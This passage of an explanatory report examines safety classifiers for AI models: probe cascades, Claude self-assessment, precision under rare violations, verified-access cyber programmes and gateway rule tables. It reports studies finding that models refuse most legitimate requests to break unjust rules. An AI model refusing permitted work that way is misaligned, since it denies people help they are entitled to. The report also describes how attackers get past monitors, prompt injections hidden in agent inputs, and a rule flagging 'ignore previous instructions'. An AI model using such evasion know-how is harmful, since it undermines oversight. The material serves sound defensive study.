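Google and OpenAI also use cascades, according to a summary in *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design. Google's cascade passes about 8 per cent of traffic to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and gives better results than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Google found it hardest to make the cheap first check work on both long and short inputs. For GPT-5's thinking models, OpenAI used a fast classifier to identify biology content, then a reasoning model to decide whether the user could receive the answer.

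The second stage of a cascade uses more compute than the first, but it can't catch anything the first stage misses. If the first stage catches 98 per cent of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95 per cent of those, the system catches about 93 per cent. Even a perfect second stage would raise this to 98 per cent.

### Checks on every token

Anthropic cut the cost of the first stage by replacing its cheap classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula that reuses numbers Claude has already computed while writing its answer. At each token, Claude's internal state includes a long list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

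p = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. This calculation takes almost no computing power because Anthropic doesn't have to run a second model.

The probe produces a new probability after every token, so the system can stop an answer partway through. However, a single odd token can produce a very high probability in a harmless text. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the sums over a window of consecutive tokens and convert that average into a probability. Suppose one token in a ten-token window has a sum of 8 and the other nine have sums of −2. The odd token alone would give a probability above 99.9 per cent, but the average of the ten sums is −1, which gives 27 per cent.

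Training is also difficult because Anthropic labels whole exchanges, and many harmful answers begin with harmless text. A probe that learned to flag all these openings would also interrupt many harmless answers. The training procedure therefore gives extra weight to the tokens that matter most for the harmful label, so the probe can rate an opening as harmless and change its rating when the dangerous part appears.

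In the finished system, a probe screens everything and the second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier. The two seem to detect different signs of harm, so they work better together than either alone. Anthropic tested the system in a shadow deployment, on real traffic but without affecting users. It flagged 0.05 per cent of that traffic and used less than a fortieth of the computing power of the single exchange classifier.

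Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on this system without finding an attack that drew highly detailed answers to all eight questions. The result is strong, but it covers only one group of subjects, and paid testing can miss attacks. Testers in the bounty programme hadn't found such an attack on the earlier cascade either, but experts outside the programme later found some, using automated tools and considerable effort.

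### Self-assessment after the answer

In October 2026, Anthropic described a way for Claude to label its own conversations. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, set out the procedure:

1. Claude answers the user as usual.
2. The system adds a short instruction that asks Claude to assess the safety of the conversation.
3. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. It adds a one-sentence explanation.

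A separate classifier would have to process the whole conversation again, whereas self-assessment reuses the intermediate results the computer still holds from writing the answer. Self-assessment adds less than 2 per cent to the computing required, according to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. These rates treat the stronger classifier's labels as correct, though they may be wrong. For example, a fraud that both models miss isn't counted as an error, while one that only Claude catches is counted as a false positive.

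Some of the agreement may also come from training. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic first trained Claude to imitate assessments by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and then rewarded it for, among other things, giving priority scores close to the stronger model's. If the agreement was measured against a similar model with similar instructions, some agreement is unsurprising.

The method works much better on more capable models. Across four model sizes, recall rose from about 16 per cent to 96 per cent at the same false-positive rate. Self-assessment also caught kinds of misuse missing from its training. When Anthropic removed the examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud, Claude's recall on those subjects hardly fell. This is an advantage over a fixed list, which covers only the harms people thought to include.

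*Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (O'Shei, 2026) argues that a small external classifier may understand less than a model checking its own work, but is at least isolated from the prompt that tricked the model. If an attacker has persuaded Claude to play a character who ignores the rules, self-assessment requires the same model to recognise the trick. Anthropic took the opposite approach in Claude Code, where it withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier that checks its actions.

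Anthropic's tests give this objection some support. When the company used self-assessment to block requests live, attackers' success rate fell only from 79 to 54 per cent, according to 凤凰网. This is partly because attackers who are blocked learn that their wording failed and can try another. Anthropic therefore uses self-assessment to monitor conversations in the background, where attackers get no such signal. Zhang and colleagues report that this monitoring has found large-scale misuse that other methods missed and has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. O'Shei expects companies to keep independent checks alongside self-assessment, which seems sensible given how often determined attackers got through.

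### How many flags are correct?

When violations are rare, even a false-positive rate of 1 per cent produces far more mistaken flags than correct ones. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a million conversations include 100 harmful ones. A classifier that catches 94 per cent of these makes 94 correct flags, but it also flags 1 per cent of the harmless conversations, or 9,999, so about one flag in 107 is correct.

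The general formula is:

precision = rd / (rd + (1 − r)f)

Here *r* is the share of conversations that are harmful, *d* is the share of those the classifier catches, and *f* is the false-positive rate. The table shows the percentage of flags that are correct, with *d* fixed at 94 per cent.

| Harmful conversations | 1% false-positive rate | 0.1% false-positive rate | 0.01% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
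| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8.6% | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.6% | 48% | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 90% | 99% |

In the worked example, catching more of the harmful conversations would barely raise the share of flags that are correct. Even if the classifier caught all 100, only 1 in 101 flags would be correct. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its value would make each flag about nine times as likely to be correct.

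Cascades help because harmful conversations make up a larger share of what reaches the second stage, which uses more compute than the first. If the first stage passes on 10 per cent of conversations, including nearly all the harmful ones, about one in 1,000 of those it passes on is harmful instead of one in 10,000. This is equivalent to moving down a row in the table. The real gain is smaller because the remaining harmless conversations resemble harmful ones, so the second stage will make more mistakes on them.

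Low precision also matters less if a single flag has no immediate consequence. 凤凰网 reports that every night Anthropic groups self-assessment flags by organisation and refers accounts with several high-risk flags in a day to its safety team. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, an innocent user with 20 conversations in a day has about one chance in 1,000 of collecting three or more flags if the errors are independent. But the errors often won't be independent. A researcher who analyses malware all day could easily collect several flags for the same mistaken reason.

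### Precision in live traffic

Developers often test classifiers on collections in which violations are far more common than in real use. A classifier's precision depends on how common violations are, so its precision in such a test is a poor guide to its precision in live traffic. OpenAI (2026) describes a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM) nobody has catalogued yet, since companies can find known images by comparing digital fingerprints. The model card reports offline tests and live traffic separately, and devotes a section to interpreting precision in live traffic.

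OpenAI estimated that, on images users had uploaded, its new classifier would flag 48 per cent fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). With as many correct flags among 52 per cent as many flags in total, each flag is about 1.9 times as likely to be correct. This agrees with OpenAI's statement that precision, the share of flags that are correct, roughly doubled. A deployer can't work out from the doubling alone how many reviewers to hire, because precision could have risen from 5 to 10 per cent or from 40 to 80 per cent.

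Two early users of the classifier gave more direct figures. At the AI company fal, reviewers confirmed 72 per cent of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material, but precision should be highest for those flags. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, though a company may not ban someone even when the flag is right. The same classifier could have much lower precision on a platform where abuse is rarer.

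A single average can hide large differences in recall between groups of victims. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3 per cent of abusive images whose victims were tagged as Black, but between 84.5 and 90.3 per cent for the other racial groups. If the test images resemble real ones, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. Rodriguez and colleagues still credit OpenAI for publishing the breakdown. Other developers of such classifiers publish no model cards, so outsiders can't tell whether their products do better.

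### Tests of over-refusal

Over-refusal means refusing acceptable requests. Researchers first measured it with harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. XSTest (2023) is a small set of handwritten questions, and OR-Bench (2024) is a much larger set generated by language models. A model that refuses many of these questions is probably reacting to alarming words. But ordinary users ask few questions like this, so the results don't show how often they will be refused.

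Developers now also count refusals on real conversations. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds in their first comparison so that the classifiers would refuse 0.1 per cent of the chatbot conversations in WildChat, a public collection. Anthropic retuned Fable 5's biology classifiers in August 2026 and cut fallbacks by 85 per cent in its own tests, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic优化Claude Fable 5模型生物安全机制，减少85%误拦截* (2026).

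A company that sets its own rules needs a different test for its classifier. *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) presents nine policies for a technology organisation and 25 requests for each, 225 in all. Slightly more than half of the requests comply with the policies, but many of those resemble violations. For instance, one policy forbids requests for temporary session files, but an acceptable request asks the system to store some working files temporarily. A classifier had to recognise the compliant requests and identify which policy each of the others broke.

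The test covered six open models, none trained specifically as a guard model. The best result was 55.11 per cent, from gpt-oss-120b with all nine policies in a single prompt. Cisneros-Velarde reports each type of error as a share of all 225 requests, which makes false positives look rarer than they are. For gpt-oss-120b, false positives were 24.44 per cent of all requests but 46 per cent of compliant requests. The model passed only about 8 per cent of violations as compliant, but it assigned more than a third of all violations to the wrong policy. Ordinary traffic would produce fewer false positives, since these requests are deliberately difficult.

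Accuracy alone can be very misleading on such a test. Gemma 3 1B, a tiny Google model, reached 53.33 per cent accuracy with one way of asking the question, and Cisneros-Velarde uses results like this to argue for smaller models. But Gemma labelled about 96 per cent of all requests compliant and correctly identified only two of the 105 violations. A rule that approved everything would have scored about the same. Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model, reached the same accuracy and was a little more useful, though it still labelled about 70 per cent of violations compliant.

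With the same policies and requests, Llama 3.1 8B's score depended heavily on how the question was phrased. When asked about one policy at a time, the model flagged every request and scored zero. It scored 53.33 per cent when the request was first turned into a step-by-step plan and the model was then asked whether the plan was associated with the forbidden action.

Checking each policy separately also gives a classifier more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 5 per cent of acceptable requests under each policy, and the errors are independent, it will wrongly flag 37 per cent of them when it checks nine policies. The same applies when a company runs many specialised classifiers side by side, so each one needs a much lower false-positive rate than it would alone.

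## What context changes the outcome, and how is it verified?

Even the best classifier can't label some requests correctly from their wording alone. An order to the pharmacy's agent for ten packs of morphine reads the same whether a pharmacist or a thief typed it. The system also needs context: who is asking, under what authorisation, what the deployer built the agent to do, what came earlier in the conversation, how old the user is, and which country's law applies.

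Context that changes the outcome can reach the system in two ways. The user can claim it in the text, or the system can check it against a source the user doesn't control.

| Context | Claimed in the text | Checked outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | "I'm the pharmacist" | A staff login that the owner issued to a registered pharmacist |
| Authorisation | "The doctor approved this" | The doctor's approval in the prescription system |
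| The deployer's purpose | "You also give general medical advice" | The pharmacy's own instructions to the agent |
| Earlier conversation | "You agreed to this yesterday" | The stored conversation |
| Age | "I'm 21" | An identity document |
| Country | "I'm ordering from Spain" | The address on the pharmacy's licence |

Context can change a request's label, or only the decision about whether to help. American shops sell melatonin, a sleep aid, as a food supplement, but in Britain it needs a prescription, so the same order is routine in one country and regulated in the other. A request for a penetration test is still labelled high-risk dual use when it comes from a verified professional, but the system may then help.

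AI systems should treat earlier messages in a conversation with particular care. If a staff member mentions that he sells tablets to friends and then orders morphine, the system should count the first message against the order. But a stored conversation only proves what the user wrote, not that it was true, and repeating a claim over ten messages does not verify it.

### Why believing claims rewards lying

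Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for help with a penetration test, and 50 of them are attackers. At first, nobody knows that authorisation affects the classifier's decision. Of the 950 professionals, 380 happen to mention that a client has hired them, and one attacker says the same. The claim is then strong evidence, because only one in 381 people who make it is an attacker.

If the developer sets the classifier to allow any request that includes the claim, everyone who wants help has a reason to include it, and people will learn that it works. Once all 1,000 people make the claim, 5 per cent of those making it are attackers, the same share as among everyone who asks, so the claim no longer helps to identify attackers. Before then, the rule may even do harm, because attackers who study the system will probably learn the right phrase sooner than honest newcomers, who will still be refused.

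Anyone can type that they run a security firm, but if the system checks for a business registered at least a year earlier and for certified staff, faking the claim takes money and leaves records. A determined criminal could still do it, but far fewer people will.

A system can still act on some unverified claims. It can generally accept a claim that makes it stricter, because people seldom gain by inventing one. If a user writes that he is fourteen, the system can apply its limits for teenagers without asking for proof. It can also accept a claim when the user would gain little by lying, as when a customer who says she is a nurse asks for a dose that is printed on the packet.

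### The agent's purpose

The deployer's purpose is the easiest kind of context to check, because the deployer writes it down before any user arrives. In the Microsoft study *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) built a classifier around this purpose. They start from three trusted sources, which take priority in this order when they conflict: the organisation's policies, the agent's role, and the developer's configuration. A lower source can fill gaps left by a higher one, but it can't permit what the higher one forbids. A model condenses all three into an "Intent Profile", which lists the agent's mission, its permitted tasks, its tools, the data it may use and what it must never do.

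The user's own intent is deliberately absent from the profile. It may be honest, mistaken or malicious, so the classifier judges it against the profile. The classifier then applies these rules in order and stops at the first that fits:

1. A request with an explicit attack objective, such as stealing data or overriding the agent's instructions, is **malicious**. At the pharmacy, this would cover an order to ignore the rules and send out patients' records.
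2. A deliberate attempt to use the agent for something outside its purpose is **abusive**. An example is a staff member who disguises his history essay as a stock report so that the agent will write it.
3. Any other request outside the agent's purpose is **out-of-scope**, such as an innocent question about train times.
4. Everything else is **benign**.

When a request fits more than one label, the order of the labels determines which one applies. An attack is therefore labelled malicious even if it also takes the agent away from its purpose. The label also depends on which agent receives the request. Analysing the text of a prompt injection is part of the job for an agent that studies security threats, but not for one that plans holidays.

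To test this, Copty and colleagues built a set of 887 examples across 35 invented agents. A fixed procedure chose each label before GPT-5.4 wrote a request to match it, so the model didn't decide what counted as correct. Human reviewers checked 100 of the examples and agreed with 98 of the labels. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then classified the requests with three different amounts of context. The scores below are F1 percentages.

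| What the classifier received | Average | Malicious | Abusive | Out-of-scope | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The interaction only | 43 | 41 | 70 | 2 | 60 |
| The interaction and the original documents | 45 | 50 | 57 | 8 | 64 |
| The interaction and the Intent Profile | 79 | 72 | 86 | 76 | 82 |

Adding the original documents raised the average by only two points (middle row), even though they contained the facts from which the profile was drawn. The profile raised it by another 34 points. Without the profile, the classifier usually labelled out-of-scope requests benign. It evidently had trouble working out an agent's limits from raw policy text while also judging a request.

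The size of the gain may differ at real companies. The policies were short invented summaries, while a real firm's rules are spread over many documents. The same model, MAI-Thinking-1, wrote the profiles and selected which test examples to keep, so the profiles and examples may reflect the same criteria for what fits a purpose.

In a second experiment, using other people's data, Copty and colleagues ran four agents from AgentDojo more than 10,000 times, nearly always with an attack hidden in the material the agents handled. They tested how well several monitors detected the runs in which the attack had succeeded. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen successful attack a higher score than a randomly chosen other run. Their monitor reached 94.9 per cent with the profile, 89.7 per cent with the agent's raw configuration instead, and 84.3 per cent with neither.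 AlignmentCheck, an existing monitor that compares the agent's actions with the user's request, reached 90.9 per cent.

However, AlignmentCheck did better overall at the fixed threshold that Copty and colleagues also report. About 96 per cent of its flags were correct, against 76 per cent for the profile-based monitor, which caught only slightly more of the attacks. A deployer would have to choose the threshold carefully to benefit from the higher AUROC. AgentDojo also treats the user as trustworthy, so this experiment can't show how well a profile protects against a user who lies.

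In the third experiment, the profile guided a filter that rewrote or removed parts of a request before the agent received it. A run counted as a success if the agent fully carried out a benign request or fully refused any other request. The success rate was 69 per cent with no protection, 78 per cent with an existing filter called DataFilter, and 85 per cent with the profile-guided filter. Most of the advantage over DataFilter came from out-of-scope requests. Both filters scored 66 per cent on malicious requests. Success on benign requests fell from 97 per cent without protection to 91 per cent with the profile-guided filter. Adding the profile to the agent's instructions gave 83 per cent, only two points better than the best existing instruction-based method. These agents' responses were simulated, and a model graded them.

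The approach could be inexpensive. A company has to extract each agent's profile only once, unless the policies or configuration change. Copty and colleagues expect that a small, fast model could then do the checking, but they haven't tested this.

### Refusals that ignore context

In those experiments the context came from the deployer. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) studied what models do with context from the user. Its cases involve people who want to break a rule that, on the facts given, doesn't deserve obedience. Examples include a journalist working under authoritarian censorship, a housing rule that discriminates against families, and a workplace rule that an employer changed retroactively.

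The study has 1,290 cases, which Gemini 3 Pro generated. They combine 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords and clubs, with four reasons why a rule might not bind:

- The authority has no standing to impose it.
- Its content is indefensible.
- Someone applies it unfairly.
- The user has a good reason for an exception.

A control group contains cases where the rules are fair and properly applied. An automated check removed cases in which a reasonable person could defend the rule, so the injustice should be obvious. Pattison and colleagues tested 18 configurations of models from seven families on the cases, including Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4, without deployer instructions.

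The models declined to help in 75.4 per cent of the cases in which the rule didn't deserve obedience. A separate check flagged 57 per cent of these cases as calling for dangerous knowledge, which could explain some of the refusals, but the models also declined 59.6 per cent of the cases that weren't flagged. Context had some effect, since the models helped with 24.6 per cent of requests to break these rules and only 4.2 per cent of requests to break fair ones.

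The most permissive model, Grok 4, was no better at telling bad rules from fair ones. It helped in 58 per cent of the cases with a bad rule, but also in 33.5 per cent of those with a fair one. GPT-5.4 models helped in about one in ten bad-rule cases, and giving the full-sized model time to reason made almost no difference.

Pattison and colleagues also found that models often discussed whether the rule was legitimate and then declined anyway. They estimated that 57.5 per cent of responses included such a discussion, but this is probably too high, because the model that graded the responses found these discussions more often than human reviewers did.

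Two features of the study make the headline figure look worse than it is. The study counted a response as declining if the user still couldn't do what they had asked, even if it offered sympathy, information or a legal route, and some of those responses would be reasonable. The models also had only the user's account of what had happened. A tenant who describes a discriminatory rule may be leaving something out, and a model that always accepted such stories would give people a reason to invent them.

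That defence works best where a lie could do serious damage. It is weaker for the cases that needed no dangerous knowledge, where models still refused more often than they helped. Checking a passport would be excessive for those requests, and the remedy is for models to judge users' claims better. Verification makes more sense when the potential harm is high and many honest people need the help.

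### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

In cybersecurity, restrictions meant to stop attackers have also hindered legitimate work, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In February 2026, OpenAI began offering looser safeguards to people whose identity it had verified.

By May there were three levels of access, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a request and a follow-up. The user first asks for a working demonstration of a publicly known flaw, with written instructions. Security teams use such demonstrations to check that a repair worked.

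- **An ordinary user of GPT-5.5** gets a warning and a link to the access programme, or a partial answer. The model declines to write the demonstration but offers safer help, such as a tool that detects affected versions.
- **A verified user of GPT-5.5** gets the demonstration and the instructions. When the user then asks the model to try it on a live website, it declines and offers to help check systems that the user owns.
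- **A user of GPT-5.5-Cyber**, a more permissive model for specialists, gets help with the live test too. The model builds the test and tries it out on a practice system.

Neither request includes any evidence that the user may test that website. The account changes the answer because OpenAI has checked the person who holds it and accepted a description of their work. OpenAI relies on that person to stay within their authorisation. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* states that approval governs access to the model and doesn't define which systems a user may test. Developers have to enforce the agreed scope themselves by checking an agent's proposed actions against it.

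OpenAI has since reorganised this access under the name Daybreak, with a tier called Blue for most defenders and one called Red for advanced testing. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed advanced requests, such as how to bypass a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of these requests for ordinary users and 2.0 per cent for users with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available with Red, completed 95.0 per cent, compared with 57.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber.

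Blue made so little difference on this test because it removed the outer classifiers, but the model's own training still led it to refuse. OpenAI had to train a separate model to change that. The test consists of the kind of work Red is for, so it doesn't show how much Blue helps with ordinary defence.

The arrangements had become more complicated by the end of November 2026. OpenAI then gave the following access by model.

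| Models | Without Daybreak | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
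| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Blue therefore has no effect on the newest general models. This matters most to individuals, who must be at least 18 and can now apply only for Blue, although in August OpenAI had described both tiers as open to approved individuals. An independent researcher who passes the checks now gets the same safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra as someone who never applied.

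After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular users or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user also has to turn on a setting that is off by default. These steps presumably keep the looser safeguards from applying to work that doesn't need them. Approved organisations may use Daybreak only for their own internal work, and a contract with OpenAI doesn't guarantee access.

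### Anthropic's verification programmes

Anthropic also loosens its cybersecurity safeguards for people it has vetted. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers of access on October 6, replacing a single level. The tiers apply to recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but not to Fable.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
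|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and flight systems | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

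Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm must also provide evidence outsiders can confirm, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for reporting a flaw. A smaller firm without any of these can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two or more testers with certificates in offensive security, and supplies a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. The US government takes part in reviewing every application for Specialized Access.

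Some of the conditions still depend on the applicant's own statements. A company's own testing team has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and organisations attest to their own security controls. An identified organisation can lose its access if these statements turn out to be false, so it has more to lose than an anonymous user who types the same thing into a chat.

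The security conditions get stricter with each tier:

- **Defense Access** requires multi-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity besides the password, and replacement of API keys (the codes that let software use the model) at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, the second proof must resist phishing and long-lived keys are no longer allowed.
- **Red Team Access** already requires phishing-resistant logins. It adds company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, and background checks.
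- **Specialized Access** adds a single company-wide login and centrally managed devices with protection against malware.

Anthropic also requires members to let it retain their data, so it can look for misuse and have people review automated flags. Organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption for internal work. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control, but that option isn't generally available yet.

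According to an October version of the programme's page, Anthropic might turn an organisation away because its main business has nothing to do with defence or because Anthropic can't confirm who it is. Anthropic also considers the laws where the organisation operates and the risk that someone could force it to hand over access. It is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they may pass the capabilities on. The criteria don't list any countries, so an applicant can't tell in advance how much its location will count.

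Approval covers a member's own systems. A security firm that wants to use Claude for clients needs a second approval for each service, and its staff must review the finished work before the client receives it. Anthropic now also accepts applications for some defensive products, but only if customers can't direct the model or see its raw output.

Members of the cyber programme are still subject to the biology safeguards, for which Anthropic is setting up a Life Sciences Verification Program. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reported that the Fable models would keep blocking professional questions about biology and drug development, which left researchers in biology and chemistry with the Opus models. Anthropic was working with the US government on access to Mythos-class models for life scientists, and had enrolled the first participants.

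Customers request access to OpenAI's *Life science research special access program* through their account representative. OpenAI considers the applicant's biosafety and security controls as well as the intended use. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the models still do not help make weapons.

### Delay, privacy, exclusion and stolen accounts

Verification can take too long for a company under attack. Even the two-day target for Defense Access is long during an incident, and reviews for Red Team Access already take longer than the promised two weeks. Anthropic's answer is that everyday work, such as reviewing code and patching known flaws, needs no approval, and that applicants for a higher tier get a lower one while they wait if they qualify for it. Unverified users may also get an answer from a less capable model through fallback. These measures help firms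 that can do useful work at the lower level, but other firms would do better to apply before an incident.

Both companies warn members that their safeguards may still block permitted work even after approval. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

The privacy objection is harder to answer. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as a trade in which security specialists accept closer monitoring in return for models without filters. That description is broadly right, although some filters remain. A penetration tester's conversations can include a client's unrepaired flaws, which makes any stored copy valuable to a thief. The companies reply that they can't detect misuse without monitoring conversations. Anthropic's plan to let customers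 control storage would reduce the risk from stored copies, but someone would still have to examine flagged conversations. OpenAI handles data retention separately from Daybreak, so approval for Daybreak doesn't exempt a customer from retention.

Individuals and small firms have the strongest complaint about exclusion. Both companies limit individuals to the lowest tier, regardless of skill. A one-person consultancy can't meet Anthropic's requirement for two certified testers, though it might qualify through a public credit in the firm's name.

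Anthropic has tried to limit misuse by offering the results of its strongest models without direct access to them. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer a model themselves. A user who receives only a list of suggested patches has much less opportunity to misuse the model. Anthropic's enterprise customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code on these terms, and partners are building the model into their own security products. In October, Anthropic (2026) added free scans for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers to operators of critical infrastructure.

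These offers suit a volunteer who maintains a widely used program and wants to know what to fix. They are of little use to an independent tester, whose job is to show that an attack works, which requires directing the model. Independent testers are therefore still excluded, and the companies have to justify this by arguing that they can't yet supervise thousands of individuals as closely as a few large teams.

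A verified account is worth stealing because it comes with looser safeguards. Both companies therefore treat securing the login as being as important as the original check. Since September 1, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak members to use hardware security keys, small devices that won't log in to a fake website. For GPT-6 Cyber, it accepts requests only from network addresses that the customer has registered. Under Anthropic's seven-day rule, a stolen API key stops working within a week, which limits the damage but can still give an attacker several days to use it.

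None of this stops a verified employee from misusing the model, so the companies keep monitoring members after approval. When OpenAI suspends access over suspicious activity, it can limit the suspension to one person if the customer attaches a separate identifier to each user's requests. Otherwise it may suspend the whole organisation, and one stolen login could then leave a company's defenders without the model during an attack. A customer who thinks the suspension is a mistake and can't wait out the seven days has to contact support.

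## How does a label become allow, deny or restrict?

The simplest mechanism is a table that gives an outcome for each combination of category, severity and user status. The invented pharmacy's table could have four rows.

| Category | Severity | Who is asking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary medicine | Low | Any staff member | Allow |
| Controlled medicine | High | A pharmacist with a verified login | Allow |
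| Controlled medicine | High | Any other staff member | Restrict: wait for a pharmacist |
| Prescription alteration | High | Anyone | Deny |

The two rows for controlled medicines have the same category and severity, so only the login changes the outcome.

### A published table

Cisco publishes the settings of DefenseClaw, its gateway for checking AI agents' prompts, answers and tool calls. According to Cisco's *Policies*, the gateway allows each event, denies it, or asks a person and waits for approval. A deployer can choose among three ready-made profiles, and Cisco's *Defaults* lists their cut-offs.

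| Setting | Permissive | Default | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest severity that raises an alert | High | Medium | Low |
| Lowest severity that blocks | Critical | Critical | Medium |
| Human approval | Off | Off | On, from high severity |

Cisco's built-in rules label a message to an agent as a high-severity injection attempt if it contains the words "ignore previous instructions". Under the default profile's cut-offs, the gateway raises an alert and lets the message through. Under the strict profile, the message meets the conditions both for blocking and for asking a person, so the outcome depends on which rule the gateway applies first.

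Cisco's documentation is inconsistent about the default. The file of built-in values, *data.json*, blocks high severity as well as critical, and in *Policies* high severity also leads to a denial. *data.json* also contains two numbered scales, and a 4 means critical on one but high on the other. A deployer would do well to test the installed version with some messages before relying on any of these tables.

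Cut-offs can also depend on the source. In the same file, a medium-severity finding doesn't normally stop an agent from installing an add-on, but it does if the add-on is an MCP server, a connector that gives the agent outside tools. In Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, the available settings depend on the customer's status. In an earlier version of that page, any customer could choose the severity at which the filters acted, but only approved customers could turn them off.

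### Rule order, defaults and failures

When several rules fit the same request, their order matters. The AI Gateway sold by Netskope, a security company, applies access rules, then data-leak rules, then AI security checks. Netskope's *Policy Actions* explains that the first matching rule in each group applies, and that an "allow" rule ends the sequence for that event. If the pharmacy's first rule allowed everything sent to its wholesaler, the gateway would never check those messages for patients' names.

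If no rule matches, Netskope's gateway allows the traffic. That default suits an office assistant better than a pharmacy agent that can order morphine. Denying by default would be safer for the pharmacy, but it would also block every harmless staff request that the rules don't cover.

Exceptions also need care, because people tend to forget them. In DefenseClaw, a deployer can attach an exception to one exact finding, such as a published test key that looks like a real password, and give the exception a reason and an expiry date. The gateway then allows the event but still logs it.

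A checker can also crash or return an unusable reply. A system that lets the request through when this happens fails open, and one that blocks it fails closed. DefenseClaw has separate settings for unusable replies and for a gateway that doesn't respond, and both fail open by default. Cisco's *Fail modes* argues that stopping a developer's tools every time the gateway restarts is worse than a brief gap in checking.

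Cisco recommends failing closed on both unusable replies and gateway outages only for regulated services that several customers share. For a strict service with one customer, it recommends blocking actions on unusable replies but allowing them while the gateway is down. An attacker who can overload the gateway would then get actions through unchecked. DefenseClaw also has an older setting for individual agents that is "closed" by default but has no effect on this behaviour, so a deployer could easily believe an agent fails closed when it fails open.

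The pharmacy might want to fail open for blood-pressure tablets and closed for morphine. It can't use the classifier's label to tell them apart, because the label is missing. It would have to use something that doesn't depend on the classifier, such as the product's stock code.

### Choosing cut-offs by expected cost

A table of cut-offs doesn't explain why they were set at those values. The usual principle is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets this out for classifiers. Following it can mean acting against the more likely label. For example, a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because the loss from fraud would be so large.

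A doctor can withhold treatment, treat, or test first. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two probabilities of disease between which testing is the best choice. Restricting a request is a similar middle option, between allowing and denying it.

Let *p* be the chance that a request is harmful, *B* the benefit of answering a benign request, and *H* the harm of answering a harmful one. *H* should count only uplift, the harm beyond what other tools already make possible. Suppose that restriction keeps a share *b* of the benefit and a share *h* of the harm. The expected values are then:

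- Allow: (1 − p)B − pH
- Restrict: (1 − p)bB − phH
- Deny: 0

Allowing beats restricting when the benefit that restriction would give up is larger than the harm it would prevent, or (1 − p)(1 − b)B > p(1 − h)H. In terms of the odds that the request is harmful, this is:

p/(1 − p) < (1 − b)B / ((1 − h)H)

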